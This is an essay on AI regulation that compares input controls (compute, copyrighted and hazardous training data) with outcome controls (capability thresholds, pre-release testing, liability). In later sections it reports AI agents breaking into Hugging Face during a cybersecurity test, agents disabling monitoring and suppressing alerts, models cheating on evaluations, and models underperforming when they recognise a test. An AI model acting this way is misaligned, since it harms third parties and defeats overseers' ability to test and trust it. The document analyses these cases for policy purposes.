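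If the law defined AI research too broadly, a car maker that spent heavily on self-driving software might have to prepare plans for preventing a chatbot from helping to build weapons. If the definition were too narrow, companies could leave out some of their spending by assigning researchers or servers to other departments. Regulators could check total spending against tax records and audited accounts, but they would still have to decide which spending was for AI.

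Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but is a weaker indicator of what a company can build. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product may have almost no revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York replaced a compute-based test for large developers with a revenue-based one. The earlier version covered companies that spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, even if they had no sales.

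In both states, the revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue that relied on smaller training runs, distillation and long reasoning would have no duties under either law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover such a company only if its spending alone could trigger the duties.

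## Controls on training data

Developers need text as well as chips, and most of it comes from people who never agreed to supply it. Authors, publishers and website owners have responded by suing and by blocking the programs that collect web pages. Most of them want payment or control over their work rather than slower AI, but their actions still limit an input. Some biosecurity researchers want to keep a small amount of data away from AI models because it could help someone make a biological weapon. So far, the broad restrictions on text have had little measurable effect on what models can do, but withholding narrow sets of data has clearly made models worse at related tasks.

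### What US courts have decided

US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. The outcome of dozens of lawsuits now depends on whether fair use covers training an AI model.

In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on copyrighted books but had wrongly downloaded millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US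 judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

The settlement cost Anthropic about as much as it spent on compute and infrastructure in two weeks of the third quarter of 2026. It also penalizes piracy rather than putting a price on training. Anthropic could have bought a copy of every book in the settlement for less than $10 million, assuming $20 each. Charging $3,000 for every book's worth of training text would be a far harsher control. If a book contains 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have paid $450 billion for the 15 trillion tokens it used to train V3.

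Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts. He and the judge in a similar case against Meta both limited their decisions to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, holding that Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research company, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Ross had trained its search system on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for court opinions. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court gave little weight to the fact that users never saw the headnotes, because Ross was building a competing product. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, since Ross's system retrieved passages from existing opinions rather than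 generating text.

The court also considered whether Ross had a substitute for the headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, but the headnotes were quicker to use. The judges said that "ease is not a justification for copying." If other courts adopt this reasoning, evidence that a model does as well without copyrighted text could hurt its developer in court.

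A larger case against OpenAI and Microsoft is still undecided. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that OpenAI has quoted a US government brief in its defense. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits in November, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

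If the publishers win, developers will probably have to license more of the text they train on. OpenAI already pays some news publishers for their archives. Licensing would make text more expensive but still available, and the richest laboratories could most easily afford it.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated crawlers may visit and which pages they may copy. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that in less than a year, owners had used these files to restrict about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and in other major collections. Nearly 45% of the text came from sites whose terms of service imposed some restriction. Crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, but somebody has to interpret terms of service, so developers can more easily overlook them.

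Robots.txt is only a request, and critics have accused several AI developers of ignoring it. The EU's AI Act gives these requests more force by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs.

Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies that somebody already has. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, respects robots.txt when it visits a site. But *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive and found about 353,000 robots.txt files that named its crawler. The owners probably changed their files after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

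### Training without the blocked websites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much developers lose by respecting opt-outs. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They trained small models (1.5 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens from each version. For another model, they also removed pages from 1,158 news publishers, about 4% more of the text.

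| Training text | General knowledge (MMLU test) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 32.0 | 42.5 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 32.0 | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 31.8 | 42.6 |

The model trained without the blocked sites has a slightly higher average because of one two-choice test, on which the model trained with those sites scored barely above chance. On the other nine tests, the model trained with them was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to matter.

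The filtered models were less able to learn facts from tables and lists, and less able to reject false statements written to mislead them. Losing text from major medical publishers also reduced their specialized medical knowledge.

The overall effect was small partly because other websites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with *The New York Times*. After the filtering, 0.267% still did, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained.

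Fan and colleagues trained each model on the same amount of text, drawn from a much larger supply, so they tested the effect of losing variety, not quantity. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen to a developer that needs all the text it can find. A frontier model might also learn more from specialist sources than models this small can.

### Synthetic text, simulated practice and repetition

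The simplest way to get more from a fixed dataset is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as an equal amount of new text. Later passes helped less and eventually stopped helping. If this holds for larger models, a developer that lost 8% of its text could repeat some of the rest with little loss in performance.

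Developers can also train on synthetic data. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained a small programming model, phi-1, on 7 billion tokens. About a billion were textbooks and exercises written by an OpenAI model, and the rest was carefully selected web text. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with about 34% for StarCoder, a much larger model trained on a trillion tokens. Some critics suspected that phi-1's exercises resembled the test problems too closely, which would have inflated its score.

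Developers can train models through practice in simulated environments instead of on text. A developer might give a model a copy of a software project with a bug in it and let it edit the code. A program then runs the project's tests, and the results guide reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model this way on mathematics and programming problems, without first showing it human solutions, although the underlying model had learned language from ordinary text.

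Synthetic text and simulated practice both replace data with compute, because a model must generate every example or attempt. A shortage of text therefore makes chips more valuable, and a developer that faces chip controls can produce less of either substitute.

### Restrictions or a shortage of text

The timing suggests that opt-outs and lawsuits did not start this research. The studies of repetition and of phi-1 appeared by June 2023, around the time that large websites began to block OpenAI's crawler. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI that December.

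The subjects of the research also suggest that restrictions were not its main cause. Fan and colleagues found that the sites most affected by opt-outs covered news, science and technology, and health. If restrictions had been the main cause, we would expect developers to have concentrated on replacing that material. Instead, they used simulated practice most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. These methods also teach skills that are rare in web text, such as long chains of reasoning, so developers would have wanted the methods even with unlimited text.

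By a rough calculation, if developers started from the 15 trillion tokens of text that Caputo cites and tripled the amount each year (an assumption), they would use up the world's estimated 300 trillion in about two years and nine months. Losing 8% of the supply would bring that date forward by about one month, and losing 45%, the share that terms of service restricted in C4, by about six and a half months.

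On these figures, growing demand matters much more than the restrictions. However, the calculation treats all text as equally useful, and Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions would leave developers with older text and less news. A court ruling against OpenAI could remove far more text than crawler blocks have. So far, restrictions probably explain only a small part of the shift to synthetic data and simulated practice.

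### Filtering hazardous text before training

Most developers try to prevent misuse by training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, and anyone who can download its weights can undo the refusals with a little more training. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns from them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and flagged every training document containing at least two of them. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining set. For the last stage of training, another version used a small AI classifier to restore harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took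 less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for dangerous information without containing it. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, while random guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

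They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related scientific text. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards have consistently failed within several hundred. The comparison below is with circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's processing of harmful material.

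| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little hazardous knowledge | Little hazardous knowledge |
| Further training on harmless articles | Safeguard holds | Safeguard soon fails |
| Further training on hazard-related text | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
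| Hazard-related training and the answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, so a determined group could run a much longer one. The results also come from small models and a test of factual knowledge, and do not show whether a filtered frontier model would be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

A model trained on filtered data can still read the removed documents if it has a search tool, because they remain public. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information by searching gains little from the model. That argument is stronger when the model only retrieves simple facts than when it can combine and explain many technical papers.

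The researchers also tried replacing hazardous facts with false ones, using documents that another AI model had rewritten. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. The altered documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Biological models without virus data

Developers of some biological models, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, have also left sensitive data out of training. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related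 tests as a result, and that Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving human viruses.

Later training on the kind of data excluded from Evo 2 can restore some of the ability. Because the model's weights are published, the exclusion provides limited protection as long as that data is freely available.

### Why some data is harder to replace

A fact about a football match or historical event may appear on thousands of websites, so removing a few publishers from the training data changes little. But a measurement of how a particular virus behaves may come from a single laboratory after months of specialized work. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

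Synthetic data is also less useful here. A computer can check in seconds whether a program works, but only an experiment can confirm most predictions about a virus. A model that could generate accurate measurements would already have the ability that the missing data was meant to provide.

| | General web text | Public text on hazardous biology | New laboratory data on dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
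| Who can withhold it | Millions of website owners, separately | Each developer, from its own models | The laboratories that produce it |
| Main substitutes | Republished copies, other sites, synthetic text | The same text, supplied in a prompt | More experiments, or perhaps plentiful genetic data |
| Evidence on removing it | Almost no effect on general tests | Chance-level scores on one test | Indirect, from models without viral sequences |

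The last substitute in the table is the main uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need experimental results to predict how a virus will behave, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models become good at making such predictions from plentiful data, withholding scarce data will achieve less.

Dangerous data still has an advantage over compute as a target for regulation. More compute improves a model at nearly everything, whereas data on a virus mostly improves it at tasks involving viruses. A rule on that data therefore targets the harm more directly and interferes less with other uses of AI.

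### Proposals for controlled access

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Their rules would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can take back datasets that are already public.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
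| 2 | Certain properties of viruses that threaten animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Properties that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

At the top levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there and take away only results that reviewers had checked. The system would not let them export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

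An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, unlike many US biosafety policies, which apply only to institutions that accept government grants.

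More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The framework would restrict about 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with one of the framework's proponents. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar checks on the users of biological models, which would help when a model has already learned from sensitive data.

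### Objections from open science

Biologists have benefited greatly from sharing data. AI models that predict how proteins fold, for instance, were trained on a public database of protein structures. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that restricting large amounts of data would be impractical and would more likely hinder research. Supporters of the data levels agree, and say they want to restrict only a narrow band of data. But Level 1 includes ordinary genetic sequences from a very wide range of viruses, and laboratories around the world routinely share these sequences.

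Outbreaks are the hardest case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the rules would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But officials would first have to decide that an outbreak was significant, and they often need early data to do that.

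Scientists also have reason to expect delays, because the US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data and its committees can take months. Some applicants have complained that decisions are arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals respond to those complaints, but they would need staff and money. Secure environments with enough compute to train AI models would also be expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

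Controlled access might make some data more useful. Judd (2026) argues in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data is scattered across separate systems that work poorly together. A managed system could impose common formats, which would help legitimate researchers train better models.

A laboratory abroad could undermine the rules by publishing data that American scientists had to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the rules can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar ones.

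## Rules on what a model can do or the harm it causes

Leaving virus data out of training is an indirect way to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. A government can also restrict the ability itself, or hold developers responsible for the harm their models cause, and let them choose their own data, chips and methods. Outcome controls on AI already exist. Companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Governments test models before release, and courts can hold developers liable after their models cause harm.

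### Why swapping inputs gains a developer less

Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself. The rule would apply whether a developer reached that ability with 100,000 chips, with a tenth as many and better algorithms, or by training on the answers of a competitor's model. Let $F(K,L)$ now stand for a model's capability. An input control limits $K$, so the developer uses more $L$ to keep $F$ high. An outcome control limits $F$ itself, so the limit holds however easily one input replaces another.

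Supporters also expect such rules to change what developers invent. Power plants had a reason to pay for better scrubbers once each extra ton they removed was worth money, and AI developers might likewise invest in safety if it helped them pass a test or avoid paying damages. Four possible inventions would help a developer in different ways:

| Invention | Cap on training compute | Test for a dangerous ability | Liability for harm |
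|---|---|---|---|
| Training the same model with a third of the compute | Allows a stronger model | No help in passing | No effect on damages |
| Removing hazardous documents from the training data | No help | Helps the model pass | Lowers expected damages |
| Blocking dangerous requests to the finished model | No help | Helps only if testers leave the block in place | Lowers expected damages |
| Making the model do badly when it recognizes a test | No help | Helps the model pass | No effect on damages |

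Only the outcome controls reward the second and third inventions, which make models safer. But a test also rewards the fourth, as Europe's laboratory tests rewarded car makers for taping over the seams of their cars.

Ability is also only a proxy for harm, though a closer one than compute. A model that can find software flaws can help attackers or the people who fix those flaws. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a rule on underlying ability would treat them alike, but a rule on harm might treat them differently.

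### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says this threshold can be met in two ways: a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, so that one year brings as much as two would have before.

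The doubling counts only if AI's own work plausibly caused a substantial part of it. A laboratory that doubled its pace by buying chips or hiring staff would not meet the threshold. So although the rule appears to be about outcomes, Anthropic has to estimate how much each input contributed before applying it.

On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

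Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

Outsiders can check a result more easily than a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had inside access to Anthropic's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A threshold of twice as fast falls well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't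 show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's private figures implied a speedup of 1.97 by METR's calculation, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. If they had, Anthropic took nearly four months to say so, enough time at the doubled pace for nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old one.

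Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and by AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. In the policy, it also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

There is some evidence that the framework directs research towards safety. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it might have done the same research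 without a framework, since its safeguards also protect its business.

A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in ten weeks between late April and early July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change or ignore a threshold that they cross in a seemingly harmless way, but to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has crossed no threshold. If that is right, most of the protection comes from the company's judgment, and the main effect of a threshold is that the company has to explain its decisions.

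### Testing before release

The US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It could work as an outcome control, because testers can examine what a model does without asking how the developer built it. But while the framework remains unpublished, developers don't know which abilities would cause trouble or how much ability is too much, so they cannot aim their research at passing. By contrast, engineers could look up the price of a sulfur dioxide allowance.

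Testing shortly before release also misses harm that models do earlier. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A government test scheduled for the month before release could easily have come after the break-in, and the cybersecurity test itself gave the agents the opportunity to do harm.

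California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its usual protections while experimenting with and training models. Testers have a reason to do this, because they learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. Tests of raw ability therefore need much stronger containment than ordinary use does, a burden that a rule on compute does not impose.

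*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, put independent evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company has voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework. A law would impose the same costs on competitors that haven't taken these steps, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in it as well as a safety one.

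### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

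California relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and another that lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with a community's shared rights. It wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

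OpenAI admits losing control of its agents in about 80 incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far higher figure. But the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and left its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications alone. A rule that charged OpenAI only for the damage would therefore have cost it little. California's case depends more on how OpenAI ran its experiments and what it told the public about them. Liability law like this regulates a developer's precautions, much as the EU's AI Act does, but officials enforce it after an incident.

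OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit also shows how hard it can be for officials to detect the harm they want to punish. California says OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and has publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. Sulfur dioxide regulators did not face this problem because they had meters on every smokestack.

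### A ban on precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter outcome control. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government or otherwise disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty."

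The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions.

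Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that existing models already qualify. The bill's sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. This is a serious problem if the bill is meant to give developers a limit to stay under, because the leading developers would exceed it on the day the law took effect. It matters less if the bill is meant to stop frontier development, because the pause would do that anyway.

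Anthropic's statement to investors that AI was on course to double its pace of progress would help a prosecutor under this bill. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could lead to prison, a company has less reason to look closely, invite METR in or publish what it finds. Anthropic's milder consequences make it less risky to be candid, but they also give the company less reason to stay below the threshold.

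*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the current Congress. In November, Casar suggested a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, for the next Congress. Lawmakers would have to define that term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

### Measuring ability

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The researchers also concluded that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

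METR ran into this problem earlier in the year. In March, METR researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of METR's tasks, so the tests gave little information about its upper limit. METR also had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

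Suppose a law barred models with a horizon above 24 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate would be half the limit, but the top of its interval would be almost three times the limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The rate of doubling changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of progress, errors of these sizes correspond to months of development:

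| Source of uncertainty | Possible error | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Opus 4.6's interval compared with its central estimate | 5.5 times | About 9 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times | Just over 4 months |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 times | 1 to 2 months |

A threshold on the pace of improvement, such as Anthropic's, avoids some of these errors because it doesn't depend on the absolute level. But somebody then has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that this is no easier.

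Tests also work best for tasks that a computer can check. Developers use the same kind of tasks for reinforcement learning, so models improve quickly on what testers can measure most easily. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold for automated research depends on this kind of judgment, such as choosing what to study next, and testers have few reliable ways to score it.

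The usual reply is to leave a safety margin. A news item on the investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people trying to make known chemical or biological weapons. This lets the company apply the safeguards without first establishing whether the models have crossed the threshold.

A regulator with a 24-hour limit that wanted a margin wide enough to cover the top of Opus 4.6's interval would have to bar every model with an estimated horizon above about 4.4 hours. The rule would take effect roughly nine months earlier and hold back many models that were actually under the limit. A margin also doesn't prevent mistakes in applying the safeguards. Anthropic disclosed one instance in which people used its models without the required biological protections, though it found no evidence of misuse.

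### Models that cheat on tests

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model behaves differently while taking it. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of the model cheating (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that it was safe.

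Hugging Face believes the agents attacked it to get the answers to their cybersecurity test. METR investigated separately and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents broke into another company's computers because of an evaluation. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had disabled its monitoring and suppressed alerts.

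Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized emissions tests, so the company knew its cars were cheating. During training, an AI model can learn to cheat without anyone intending it, because cheating earns a higher score. Its developer may then report a false result in good faith. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to look for cheating, but the developer may still not find it.

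Outside evaluators with inside access can check more than a model's score. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results were misleading. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small, vaguely worded survey of how people used the model.

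Companies still control what evaluators can publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about Anthropic's pace of research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave everyone else to rely on METR's word. A government inspector could see the full evidence and, unlike METR, have the power to act on it.

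### Abilities that appear after the test

A test measures a model on one day, with the tools and instructions the testers used. Customers may later connect it to better software, let it reason for 100 times as long, or train it further for a particular job. If its weights are public, anybody can make these changes without telling the developer.

A company with a closed model can retest it after each major change and withdraw it if necessary. Neither option is available once the weights are public. Testers can try to anticipate later gains in capability by training the model on dangerous material and giving it good tools. But these tests measure what somebody might do with the model, and they can miss methods that nobody has invented yet.

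Sanders and Casar's bill addresses this by covering a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superintelligent abilities. This closes an obvious gap, but a developer would have to predict how easy the modification would be. Anthropic's decision to count expected models is similar. Both rules apply early enough to help only because they rely on a forecast instead of a measurement, and the developer and the regulator may dispute that forecast.

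### Damages too large to pay

Liability avoids some of these problems because a court can wait and see what happened. But it only deters a company that can pay. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by $\Delta p$. If the harm would be $H$ and the developer has assets of $A$, the precaution is worth $\Delta p\times H$ to society, but the developer expects to save only

$$\Delta p\times\min(A,H)$$

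because it cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. The table takes a precaution that lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The company sizes are invented. The largest harm is a million deaths, valued at the $9.3 million each that Ito and Sallee used for road deaths.

| Developer's assets | Harm | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the developer | Value to the developer and its insurer, with $1 billion of cover |
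|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $500 billion | $9.3 trillion | $9.3 billion | $500 million | $501 million |

Compulsory insurance solves the problem in the first row, where a small developer could cause a large accident. It does almost nothing in the last row, because no insurer could cover trillions of dollars. Even in the first row, the developer takes more care only if the insurer charges careless companies more, so the insurer has to measure the risk. Car insurers do this using millions of past claims, but there is no such record for AI disasters.

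The remaining options do not depend on how much money a company has. Prison sentences, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, threaten executives personally. Court orders, as in the California suit, can stop a dangerous practice after a small accident, before it causes a large one. Both still require officials to discover the practice in time, and neither helps after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

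### Choosing which models to test

Regulators who prefer outcome controls still have to decide which new models to examine. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If four of the five dangerous models are among the 20 trained with the most compute, testing only those 20 would find the four for $20 million.

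This is the best argument for using compute thresholds such as the EU's as a first filter. But with such a filter, developers can avoid the test by substituting other inputs for compute, even if substitution would not help them pass it. If better algorithms and distillation bring two more of the five dangerous models below the cutoff, the same $20 million of testing finds only two of the five.

An input rule can also apply before there is a model to test. The Hugging Face agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released, so a regulator who waited for release would not have examined them.

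Regulating inputs matters again where a government cannot legally require tests. The United States can require an American company to submit its model for testing but cannot require this of a Chinese company, though it can restrict the chips that company buys. Sanders and Casar want export controls to help prevent superintelligence abroad, and Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China.
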